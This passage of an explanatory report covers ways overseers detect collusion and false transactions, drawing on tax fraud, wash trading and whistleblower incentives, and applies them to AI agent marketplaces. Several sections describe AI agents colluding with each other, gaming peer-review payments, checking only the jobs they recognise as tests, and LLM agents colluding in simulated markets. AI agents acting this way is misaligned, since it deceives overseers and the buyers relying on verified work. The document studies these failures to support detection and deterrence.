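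A cloud host or bank usually can't hand over a customer's records to anyone who asks. The operator, as the customer, can give permission, and a marketplace can require operators to do so before they join. The host or bank should still send the records directly to the overseer, because an operator could edit any records it passed on itself.

Asking for less information also helps. In the metering example, a daily total was enough to expose the gap without revealing which companies A was interested in. To check individual requests, the overseer could send the host a fingerprint of each one and ask how many it recognises. This hides the contents only if they are hard to guess, because someone with a list of company names could calculate the fingerprint of a request for each company and look for matches.

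Some outside records are unavailable to inspectors, and others come from parties who took part in the fraud. When Luckin collapsed, the Chinese government barred the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, from inspecting the papers of auditors of companies based in China, so it couldn't review Luckin's audit. China's market regulator later fined Luckin and more than 40 other firms, and named several that had helped to inflate Luckin's figures, according to Yicai Global's *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says*. An inspector could not have relied on those firms for independent evidence.

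Some transactions have no outside record to check. An operator that runs an agent on its own computers has no cloud bill, and a host may delete its logs after a month. A missing record is grounds for suspicion only if a genuine transaction would probably have left one. A delivery of 40 pallets with no haulier, fuel receipt or weighbridge ticket is suspicious, but a genuine hour of advice by telephone may leave only an invoice and a payment. Invented advice is therefore harder to detect than an invented delivery of goods.

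## Giving a participant reason to expose the scheme

An invented hour of advice may leave no outside record, but the two people who invented it know it never took place, and either could tell an overseer. So when separate parties have agreed to lie, the overseer can try to give one of them more to gain from honesty than from silence.

### When a false record pays

Suppose a consultant sells a builder a false invoice for advice, and each ends up 50 better off. If an inspector catches them, each has to pay 600, which includes giving back the 50. A party comes out ahead on average if

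g > p × F,

where g is its share of the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If the inspector checks 5% of invoices and always recognises a false one, the expected penalty is 30, so lying pays. At 10% the expected penalty is 60, and lying doesn't pay. The break-even point is about 8.3%.

Either party can refuse, so both must expect to gain from the lie. If the builder kept 80 and offered the consultant 20, the consultant would refuse at 5% inspection, because its expected penalty is 30. But the builder could offer more. Parties who can bargain will lie whenever their combined gain, here 100, exceeds their combined expected penalty.

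Bargaining makes a partner with no assets very useful. A ghost firm that can't pay its 600 penalty leaves the pair with an expected penalty of only 60 at 10% inspection, all of it the builder's, so lying is profitable again. To deter it, the inspector would have to check more than one invoice in six, or keep checking 10% and raise the builder's penalty above 1,000. Ecuador's tax authority pursued the ghost firms' clients for much the same reason.

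### Why large groups leak

Insiders, as well as inspectors, can expose a scheme. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) argue that tax evasion is rare in large firms, even though audits are infrequent and fines are low, because too many employees see the books for it to stay secret. One of them may fall out with the boss, a new recruit may have scruples, or someone may hand the inspector the wrong file.

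If each of N insiders independently has a chance ε of revealing the scheme, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one does is about 2% with two insiders and 63% with a hundred. In the invoice example, nine insiders would be enough to raise the chance of detection above the 8.3% break-even point, even without inspections.

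The available evidence fits the argument. Kleven and colleagues cite a US study that estimated evasion at 56% for personal income that nobody else reports to the tax authority, and below 5% for income with substantial reporting by others. Audits in Denmark found less evasion in firms with more employees. Large firms also differ in other ways, such as handling less cash, so leaks may explain only part of the gap.

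The 63% figure also holds only if all hundred people know about the scheme and can prove it. Kleven and colleagues also consider a firm where employees know about the cheating only if their own pay is misreported. That firm does best by misreporting the pay of a few of its highest-paid employees. If only two people in a company of a hundred know about a scheme, it is as likely to be exposed as a scheme in a group of two. An overseer should therefore estimate how many people would have had to know, which may be far fewer than the number on the payroll.

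If one operator runs a hundred agents, this protection disappears. The agents don't decide independently whether to talk, because the operator chooses their model and instructions, can wipe their memories, and can test beforehand whether any of them reveals the scheme. If the operator is the only person who knows, the chance of a leak falls back to 1%. Luckin needed employees, relatives and shell companies to invent its sales, and any of the people involved might have talked. An operator whose agents write both sides of a transaction may need nobody else, so confirmation of a job by a hundred of those agents is no more reliable than confirmation by one.

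### What fraud examiners report about tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common method. Account reconciliation, the listed method closest to counterparty matching, exposed about 5%.

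Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Customers and vendors therefore often report fraud, although the survey gives no figure for how many of them had taken part in it.

About half the cases involved more than one perpetrator, and these were more expensive.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

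*From ACFE's results.*

Losses were also higher when the partner was a customer or vendor rather than another employee. ACFE suggests that people who work together can bypass more controls. That is plausible, but the causation could also be reversed, since a large fraud may need more people.

The survey can't show how often collusion stays hidden. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the investigation had to be complete and a perpetrator identified with reasonable certainty. Suppose that of 1,000 schemes, tips expose 43, other methods expose 57, and 900 are never discovered. Tips would account for 43% of the known cases but would have exposed only 4.3% of all the schemes.

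The share of cases with several perpetrators has the same problem, because the survey contains too many groups if they are more likely than individuals to leak information, and too few if they are better at hiding it.

### Leniency and rewards

A participant in the fraud has good reason to keep quiet, because confessing brings a penalty. Leniency programmes remove that penalty for the first participant to come forward. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a cartel of European truck makers that coordinated their prices. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members paid fines.

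In the invoice example, suppose a party that confesses first has to give back its 50 but pays nothing more, leaving it with zero. At a 5% inspection rate, silence is worth an average of 20 (50 − 30), so a party that trusts its partner will still keep quiet. But if it thinks the partner is more than about 3.5% likely to confess first, silence is worth less than zero. Each party can work this out about the other, so a small doubt can lead both to try to confess first.

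A reward can break the agreement even if the parties trust each other. Here, any reward above 20 would make confession the better choice. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggesting that American programmes paying informants a share of the fines have produced substantially more high-quality tips. Only 14% of the organisations in ACFE's survey offered rewards to whistleblowers.

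Rewards work best against larger groups. Kleven and colleagues consider an insider who reports the scheme, still pays their own fine, and receives a fixed percentage of everything the tax authority recovers, including fines. An insider then keeps quiet only if their share of the hidden income is at least that percentage. The US tax authority pays 15% to 30% in large cases. Seven insiders can't each have at least 15% of the hidden income, and four can't each have at least 30%, so at least one of them has a reason to report.

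Two equal partners each have half, so the reward would have to exceed 50%. But if the fine equals the evaded tax, any reward above 50% would let the partners evade tax, report themselves and end up better off than if they had paid honestly. A reward alone therefore can't safely turn one partner against the other, and the authority would need to raise the fine or add immunity for the informant.

An informant also has to supply evidence that an overseer can check. Otherwise a firm could report an honest competitor to collect the reward, or a disgruntled employee could invent a fraud. A consultant's confession is much more useful if it comes with the messages in which the builder asked for the false invoice.

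### Questioning the parties separately

Two people who invent a delivery will usually agree on the date and the amount, but perhaps not on who opened the gate. An overseer can question them separately, at the same time, about details that a real delivery would have had but no document records. If each of four questions has ten equally plausible answers, two people who make up their answers independently will agree on all four about once in 10,000 times.

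Honest witnesses forget things, so one disagreement is weak evidence of a lie. The overseer should ask about details that someone present would probably remember, and shouldn't tell either party what the other said, because the party who hears it may copy it.

This method is less reliable with AI agents. Two copies of one model may invent the same detail without any contact. An operator can also give both agents the same long script. But unlike someone interviewing people, an overseer who can save a copy of an agent's memory can ask a question, restore the saved copy and ask something else, without the first question having warned the agent.

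### Unannounced inspections and test transactions

If an inspector checks every tenth delivery, the merchant and the builder can predict which ones will be checked. They can make those deliveries honestly and invent the other nine with no risk of inspection. If the inspector instead chooses 10% of deliveries at random, each one has a 10% chance of being checked. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits of AI agents for the same reason.

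In ACFE's survey, organisations that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that didn't, and their frauds lasted half as long. This is a correlation, and the organisations that use them may be better run in other ways. Still, only 44% of the organisations used surprise audits, though they require little more than an unannounced visit.

An overseer can also become a party to a transaction. The FBI did this when it created a cryptocurrency token, NexFundAI, and met with firms called market makers (Fortune, 2024). Market makers normally offer to buy and sell a token so that other people can trade it easily. Prosecutors alleged that these firms also sold wash trading as a service.

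The operation led to charges against 18 people and companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*). Three market makers, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, faced charges of wash trading for NexFundAI or conspiring to do so, according to the IRS. One defendant had told a prospective client that the aim was to find outside buyers and make them lose money.

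CLS Global pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge. The court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US cryptocurrency markets during three years' probation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*). The founder of Gotbit, a fourth market maker charged in the same case, received eight months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*). The FBI created several more tokens in a later operation (IRS, *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation*).

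The FBI was the client for NexFundAI's trading, so it could hear the market makers explain what they were selling and didn't need statistical tests. Their explanations are much better evidence than a suspicious trading pattern. But a test transaction shows only what a firm will do for one client. To prove that the firm faked trades for another client, investigators still need evidence about those trades, though they now know which methods to look for.

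Most overseers can't run an undercover operation, and wash trades in a test token could mislead innocent buyers. A marketplace for AI agents can more safely plant faulty work. If a careful reviewer catches 90% of planted faults, and the faults are varied enough for its mistakes to be independent, it will approve five faulty jobs in a row about once in 100,000 tries, while an agent that approves everything will do so every time. The planted jobs have to look ordinary, because an agent that recognises a test may check only that job.

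### Paying for reports that agree

Sometimes the overseer can neither inspect the work nor plant a test, and has only the participants' reports. Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

If two reviewers are paid whenever they agree, they can call every job "good" and collect the money without looking at anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a better rule in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), which pays for agreement on the same job and subtracts for agreement between their reviews of different jobs, where honest reviewers would agree only by chance.

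Suppose 80% of jobs are good and honest reviewers always judge correctly. Two honest reviewers then agree on every shared job, while their reports on two different jobs match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each agreement is worth 1, they earn an average of 0.32 (1 − 0.68). Reviewers who always report "good" earn nothing, because their reports match as often on different jobs as on shared ones.

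The rule still fails if the reviewers coordinate on something other than quality, such as reporting "good" for even job numbers and "bad" for odd ones.

| What both reviewers do | Agree on the same job | Agree on different jobs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the work honestly | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Always report "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follow the job number | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

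Peer prediction rewards reviewers for reports that reflect shared information. The job number is also shared information, so colluders who base their reports on it earn more than honest reviewers without ever opening the work.

One repair is to choose reviewers at random from a large pool and hide the pairings. A colluder who follows the job number earns 0.50 when paired with another colluder but nothing on average when paired with an honest reviewer. Colluding then earns the group more than honest reviewing would only if the group makes up more than 64% of the pool (0.32 / 0.50). An operator who can register unlimited accounts may reach that share, so the repair depends on controlling registration.

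The overseer can also number and order the jobs differently for each reviewer. This stops colluders from using the job number as a signal, but they could use another, such as whether the file has an even number of words.

Spot checks against the truth are a stronger fix. Suppose the overseer checks 10% of the shared jobs and pays a bonus for each correct verdict among them. An honest reviewer is always right, while one who follows the job number is right half the time. The bonus would have to exceed 3.6 to offset the 0.18 that colluders gain from the agreement payments.

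Without those payments, there would be no 0.18 to make up for. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that when reviewers can coordinate on signals that take little effort to get, peer prediction can work less well than spot checks alone. An overseer who suspects collusion and can run some spot checks should probably start with them.

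Peer prediction is of little use for a single suspicious invoice. The buyer and the seller chose each other and agreed on their story, so the overseer can't pair either of them with a random stranger who saw the delivery.

### What an AI agent has to lose

Penalties, leniency and rewards all depend on the participant caring about the outcome. Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting all three for AI agents. A platform could penalize a colluding agent by lowering its score, cutting off its tools or excluding it. It could also grant immunity to the first agent that reports a scheme, and run separate whistleblower agents that earn rewards for finding collusion.

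These are mostly proposals, and the tests they cite come largely from simulated markets. In one test, Chica and colleagues added a penalty to the learning rule of pricing software, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Those programs changed their behaviour through training on the penalty, but an agent built on a finished language model can only read about a penalty unless someone retrains the model. In Cahyono's game, penalties during deployment often had little effect, whereas Luo and colleagues nearly eliminated unverified acceptance by training with a different reward.

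Idowu and colleagues also point out that an agent may collude without knowing it, and then has nothing to report. In the peer-verification game, most pairs never made an explicit agreement. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by asking about facts, such as whether the complete log arrived.

Exclusion is a weak threat if an operator can return with a slightly changed agent under a new name. A deposit avoids this problem because the operator pays before its agents start work and loses the money even if it disappears afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed a deposit system for robots and other agents that share physical tasks in *Breaking the Secret* (2026).

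Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. If several agents plan to collude, the first to report the plan with valid evidence receives the others' deposits. The reporter must also pay a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't then behave as it said they would. Encryption hides the reporter's identity.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents and 1,000 tasks, each worth 100. Colluders could monopolise tasks or block other agents' paths. Without a deposit, agents running on all three language models always colluded. With the models' randomness switched off, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63% of the time at that level and stopped only at 2,000. With high randomness, collusion fell close to zero across all the models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

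The reward and the anonymity both reduced collusion. Without the reward, GPT-5.4's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%, apparently because the risk of retaliation deterred agents from exposing the scheme.

The models responded to much smaller deposits than the theory requires. Liu and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, where two colluders take every task, the deposit must be at least half the total profit from all the tasks. If the tasks cost nothing to perform, this minimum is 50,000, 25 times the 2,000 they recommend. Real collusion may have earned far less than the worst case, or the models may have reacted to the stated threat without doing the calculation. An operator that tells its agents to ignore the threat might get a different result.

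The scheme also has trouble when the colluding group is just a buyer and a seller. Encryption can hide the reporter among ten agents, but if only two knew about the plan, the one who didn't report it can tell that the other did. Each could have demanded a deposit from the other beforehand, which the other would lose by reporting the plan. Liu and colleagues recognise this tactic and rely on anonymity to defeat it, but a pair has no anonymity unless someone else could plausibly have found out.

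The scheme's timing also makes it hard to apply to records. It rewards only reports that arrive before the harm begins, so that agents can't profit from colluding and then collect a reward as well. An overseer who already holds two matching false records would instead need to offer leniency for past conduct.

Most importantly, Liu and colleagues assume that every agent is an independent party. Suppose one operator runs both colluders and has deposited 2,000 for each. If one reports the other, the operator forfeits both deposits, but the reporting agent receives 4,000, so the operator breaks even and has no reason to let either agent report. The platform could keep part of every forfeited deposit so that the operator loses money, but the platform would still have to discover the collusion without the agents' help.

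Deposits can deter a single operator if someone outside its control is likely to catch it. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, therefore sets deposits according to the chance of detection and the size of the coalition. In one of its checks, three agents vote on a piece of work, two votes are enough to accept it, and an honest agent is assumed to have a 50% chance of noticing manipulation. Three honest voters then catch manipulated work 50% of the time. If one voter is a colluder, both honest agents have to notice, which happens 25% of the time. If two are colluders, they always outvote the third.

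For a gain of 50, the operator's deposit would have to exceed 100 with three honest voters and 200 with two. With only one honest voter, no deposit is large enough, because the vote never detects anything. The platform has to choose the voters itself and make sure they have different operators.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of false jobs an operator could have open at once. If 5% of jobs are inspected, deterring a single lie worth 50 takes a deposit of more than 1,000. If the operator could invent 100 such jobs before any inspection, and would lose the whole deposit if one were discovered, a deposit slightly above 5,000 would be enough, because the inspector would almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%). If the operator could withdraw its deposit after each job, each of the 100 jobs would need its own deposit of more than 1,000. A platform should therefore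 hold deposits until the inspections are over, although this ties up honest operators' money for longer and may keep out the smallest ones.

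## Weighing the evidence and choosing a response

These checks usually leave an overseer with a few warning signs and no proof. The right response depends on how likely the transaction is to be false and how much a wrong decision would harm an honest trader.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a marketplace for AI agents has 10,000 trading relationships, each between one buyer and one seller, and 2% of them (200) are false. A funding test flags a relationship if both sides received their first money from the same source. The test flags 80% of the false relationships (160) and 5% of the genuine ones (490), so only about one in four flagged relationships is false.

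The test looks better than that to anyone who forgets that genuine relationships outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that Stefan Axelsson warned of the same mistake in a 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, and argues that people in the field still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be.

The calculation is easier in odds:

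odds after the flag = odds before × (catch rate / false alarm rate).

Here the odds are 2/98 × 16, or about 0.33, which is a 25% chance. At a base rate of 2%, the fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, has to exceed 49 before a flagged relationship is more likely false than genuine.

The same test can be good or useless depending on the base rate. If 10% of relationships were false, 64% of the funding test's flags would be right, but only 3% would be right if 0.2% were false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The score has a likelihood ratio of 4.3, so its warnings of violence are right 47% of the time in a group where 17.3% reoffend violently, but only 8% of the time where 2% do.

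Base rates are hard to find. About 5% of Ecuadorian firms used ghost invoices each year, but that is a lower bound for one country. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that Bulgaria's tax agency marks 15,000 returns a month as high-risk and narrows them down to 500, and that audits then identify 100 taxpayers involved in VAT fraud. So even after two rounds of selection, roughly four in five of those 500 are not confirmed as fraudulent. The figures also don't show how many of the other 14,500 returns were fraudulent.

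### Adding a second test

The overseer now adds a timing test, which flags relationships whose payments come at almost exactly equal intervals. It flags 60% of false relationships and 2% of genuine ones. If its mistakes are independent of the funding test's, 96 false relationships and about 10 genuine ones are flagged by both tests, so about 91% of the relationships flagged by both are false.

But suppose half of the 490 false flags involve customers of one custodian, which funds all their wallets and sends their payments in an hourly batch. All 245 of those relationships fail the timing test too, along with about 5 of the others.

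| Rule for flagging | False relationships flagged | Genuine relationships flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding test alone | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Either test, independent mistakes | 184 | 676 | 21% |
| Both tests, independent mistakes | 96 | 10 | 91% |
| Both tests, custodian trips both | 96 | 250 | 28% |

A flag from the timing test multiplies the odds of collusion by 30 if the tests make mistakes independently, but by only about 1.2 when the custodian is in the data, because the timing test then mostly flags the same honest customers again.

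The overseer could easily have missed this. A 2% false alarm rate across all 9,800 genuine relationships would produce only 196 false alarms, so the 2% must come from a sample that contained few of the custodian's customers. A better approach is to verify a random sample of relationships and count how many genuine ones fail both tests. In a sample of 400 genuine relationships, about 10 would fail both if the custodian were the cause, and probably none or one if the tests were independent. Once the overseer has identified the custodian, it can exclude that company as a link and test the company's customers another way.

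AI agents make this problem worse because honest agents can fail tests of timing, amounts and funding at the same time. An overseer therefore needs signals with separate causes. In the x402 study, Ling and colleagues report at least two independent signals for each of the largest clusters they classify as internal.

### Counting one fact several times

Indicators drawn from the same data are especially likely to overlap. Suppose an investigator notes that a buyer pays at night, at even intervals and with no daily rhythm. If each sign is five times as common in false relationships as in genuine ones, multiplying the three ratios gives 125 and raises the probability that the relationship is false from 2% to 72%. But an agent on an hourly timer would show all three signs, and if a timer explains them all, the correct ratio is still 5 and the probability is 9%.

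An invoice, a ledger entry copied from it and a confirmation that quotes it are one piece of evidence. The investigator should trace each indicator back to its source and count the source once.

Requiring more matches before flagging anyone reduces false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models chance matches between innocent people with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. If honest pairs share one attribute on average by chance, 63% of them share at least one, 8% share at least three, and 0.4% share at least five. But a stricter rule misses more of the guilty, particularly those who took care to hide their links. The formula also assumes that matches occur independently, while a shared custodian or accountant can produce five at once.

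### Judging the total without judging each transaction

An overseer may not need to know which relationships are false. A marketplace that publishes its trading volume, or an investor who wants to know how large the market is, needs only the total.

That total can be estimated even when most individual flags are wrong. If x relationships are false, the funding test should flag

0.8x + 0.05(10,000 − x)

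of them. It flagged 650, so x is 200. The estimate doesn't say which 200, and it depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 4%, x is about 329, and if it is 6%, x is about 68. An honest overseer who isn't sure of the rate should therefore publish a range, as Ling and colleagues do for genuine x402 payments.

Their classes still describe individual payments, but a wallet's payments inside its cluster don't count against its payments to outsiders. This is fairer than rejecting all of a suspicious wallet's payments, and it gives a better total.

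Discounting can also correct a total without accusing anyone. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) leaves out records involving two relayer addresses, about 50% to 55% of the nominal records. It also searches for closed loops of up to five steps as a rough measure of wash trading, but warns that nobody has independently checked how many of those loops are wash trades or how many wash trades the search misses. Such a measure may be good enough for studying trends, but it isn't sufficient grounds for an exchange to close accounts.

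### How sure to be before acting

A response is worth its cost if the chance p that a relationship is false satisfies

p > h / (h + b),

where h is the harm it does to an honest pair and b is the benefit when the pair is false. The sums below are invented.

| Response | Harm if the pair is honest | Benefit if the pair is false | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | $100 | $1,900 | 5% |
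| Leave the volume out of rankings | $400 | $1,600 | 20% |
| Withhold a credit or refund | $2,000 | $2,000 | 50% |
| Suspend the account | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% |

A flag from the funding test has a 25% chance of being right, which is enough to justify asking questions and leaving the volume out of a ranking until the answers arrive. On these figures, two independent flags would justify suspension. If the custodian caused both flags, however, they would not be enough even to withhold a refund.

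Asking for evidence takes little effort and provides a further test. Suppose 95% of honest pairs can prove that the seller delivered, and 10% of false pairs can fake the proof. Of the 650 relationships that the funding test flagged, about 144 false ones and 25 genuine ones would fail to produce proof. The chance that a pair without proof is false is then about 85%, high enough to suspend the account. The 95% is the more doubtful assumption, since a small honest firm may keep poor records.

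A criminal case needs more evidence than this. Courts generally require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and about one in ten of the doubly flagged pairs is innocent even if the tests are independent. A group's error rate also doesn't show what a particular defendant did or knew, so prosecutors need evidence such as messages arranging the false invoice. The penalties can be severe. Mexico's 2025 tax bill proposed two to nine years in prison for issuing, buying or using false invoices, according to the congressional research office Centro de Estudios de las Finanzas Públicas.

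### Mexico's published lists

Mexico uses most of these responses against suspected issuers of false invoices. Article 69-B of its federal tax code (published online by SEFIPLAN, Quintana Roo's state finance ministry) lets the tax authority presume that a firm's invoices are false if the firm lacks the staff, premises, assets or other capacity to supply what it billed for, or if nobody can locate it. Capacity can be indirect, so a firm that subcontracts its work has a defence.

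The authority then publishes the firm's name as a suspect, on its website and in the official gazette, before deciding the case. The regional newspaper Vocero reported that one batch named 141 suspects and gave each one's tax number, main activity and the reason for the procedure. A firm has 15 days to respond and can have 5 more on request. The authority must decide within 50 days, though the count pauses if it asks for further documents. If it misses the deadline, the presumption lapses.

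Firms that fail to clear themselves go on a final list, and their invoices lose all tax effect, including for past years. This causes problems for honest customers. Suppose a builder really bought boards from a merchant that later appears on the final list. The builder has 30 days to prove that the boards arrived or to correct its tax return. If it threw away the delivery notes, it can lose the deduction for boards it received and used.

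The authority also publishes a quarterly list of firms that cleared themselves or won in court. This helps, but customers may already have left by then. Yaber Coronado (2025), in *Problemas de la aplicación de presunciones en la evasión fiscal*, argues that Article 69-B lacks the essential elements of a legal presumption and that its effects are disproportionate and irreversible.

Appeals can also be slow. A February 2025 list in the official gazette (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025) includes a company whose court case has a 2022 number. The tax court ruled against the authority in May 2023, and the authority issued a new notice in February 2024 to comply with the judgment. The company was listed anyway, so winning in court may only lead to another round of the procedure.

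### Suspending first and deciding later

In November 2025 Mexico added a faster procedure, Article 49 Bis, for firms suspected of issuing false invoices. It starts with an inspection visit, and the order for the visit also stops the firm from issuing invoices.

| | Article 69-B | Article 49 Bis |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority publishes the name | Before its decision, as a suspect | Only after a decision against the firm |
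| Invoicing during the case | The article does not suspend it | Suspended from the start |
| Firm's time to respond | 15 days, plus 5 on request | 5 working days |
| Limit for the authority | 50 days to decide, with possible pauses | 24 working days for the whole procedure |
| What the article offers buyers | Prove delivery or correct the return | Correct the return |

IMCP's *Oficios mediante los cuales se comunican el nombre y la clave* (2026) reports that the authority published the first three adverse decisions on 10 July 2026. *SAT activa la fiscalización exprés contra CFDI falsos* (Hernández Mora, 2026) warns that a suspension can halt sales, debt collection and payroll before the firm has had a chance to answer. It adds that invoices, contracts and bank transfers may not clear a firm without evidence that it did the work. Hernández Mora works for a consultancy that sells defence against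 these procedures, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the text of the code supports him on both points.

Buyers are also worse off. They have 30 calendar days to reverse the tax effect of the invoices, and Hernández Mora points out that the article doesn't expressly let them prove delivery instead. If they do nothing, the authority temporarily restricts their ability to issue invoices. A mistake about one seller can therefore stop the business of innocent customers.

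Article 49 Bis requires the authority to publish the names of firms that fail to clear themselves, but not those that succeed. An outsider who sees three adverse decisions can't tell whether the authority suspended three firms or thirty, and so can't calculate how often it suspends an honest one. The quarterly lists under Article 69-B at least allow a rough estimate.

Some measures also extend to connected companies. A bill published by Mexico's lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) covers companies that share a representative, partner or shareholder with a company that used false invoices and did not correct its taxes. El Cronista's *El fin del RFC* lists the refusal or cancellation of tax registration among the possible consequences. A shared shareholder is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the connected company falsified anything.

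A marketplace for AI agents could treat a suspect more gently, with little downside, by keeping the suspect's name private until it decides the case, letting the agent go on working, and holding the disputed payments in escrow. Suspension makes more sense if the operator could do serious damage within days, for example by withdrawing customers' money. Buyers should always be able to show that they received the work.

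### How fraudsters adapt

A fair procedure requires telling suspects why they are under suspicion. The order for a visit under Article 49 Bis, for example, must include the authority's reason. Operators can learn from these reasons what to avoid, so a test can't stay secret for long.

Colluders often adapt at little cost. In Ecuador, ghost invoices clustered just below $5,000, which avoided a rule on bank payments. In India, according to *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022), dealers hide their illegitimate sales among a larger number of fake transactions between shell companies. In each of these extra transactions, the tax on sales equals the tax on purchases, so the dealers owe no additional tax, but an inspector has to search through them all to find the illegitimate sales.

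Stopping one firm can also shift its invoicing to another. In 2021 Mexico extended Article 69-B to firms that issue invoices for a business whose own invoicing certificate is blocked, which suggests that blocked businesses had been invoicing through other firms. El Cronista reports that schemes evolve quickly and gives this as the reason for intervening earlier, at registration.

When operators adapt to a test, the overseer can mistake the test's failure for a drop in false relationships. Suppose operators learn about the funding test and start to fund each account separately, so that the test's catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. It now flags 60 false relationships and the same 490 genuine ones, so the total number of flags falls from 650 to 550. If the overseer still assumes an 80% catch rate, it estimates that only 67 relationships are false, when there are still 200.

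### Keeping some inspections random

Random inspections would reveal the mistake, because operators can't avoid them by changing their funding. If the overseer thoroughly inspects 500 relationships chosen at random, it should find about 10 false ones both before and after the operators adapt. The funding test would flag about 8 of the 10 before they adapt and about 3 of the 10 afterwards. The overseer can also use these inspections to measure the false alarm rate and check whether honest relationships fail several tests together.

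Ten false relationships in a sample of 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 3.7%, so the overseer should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions from a small change in the rate.

Random inspections also take the place of targeted ones that could have caught more fraud. With 500 inspections, the overseer would find about 123 false relationships by inspecting only those the funding test flagged. If it made 100 of those inspections random, it would find about 100 false relationships. Giving up about 23 cases is probably worthwhile, since the overseer would otherwise have no reliable way to notice that the test had stopped working. The random inspections also deter some fraud.

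Randomly withholding a response can also show whether it works. In the Indian field trial of software for finding bogus firms, Barwahwala and colleagues left a randomly chosen group uninspected. By comparing this group with the inspected one, they found that the software's accurate predictions had not significantly improved enforcement. An overseer can test a mild response, such as a request for documents, in the same way, but it shouldn't leave a dangerous account open just to improve its statistics.
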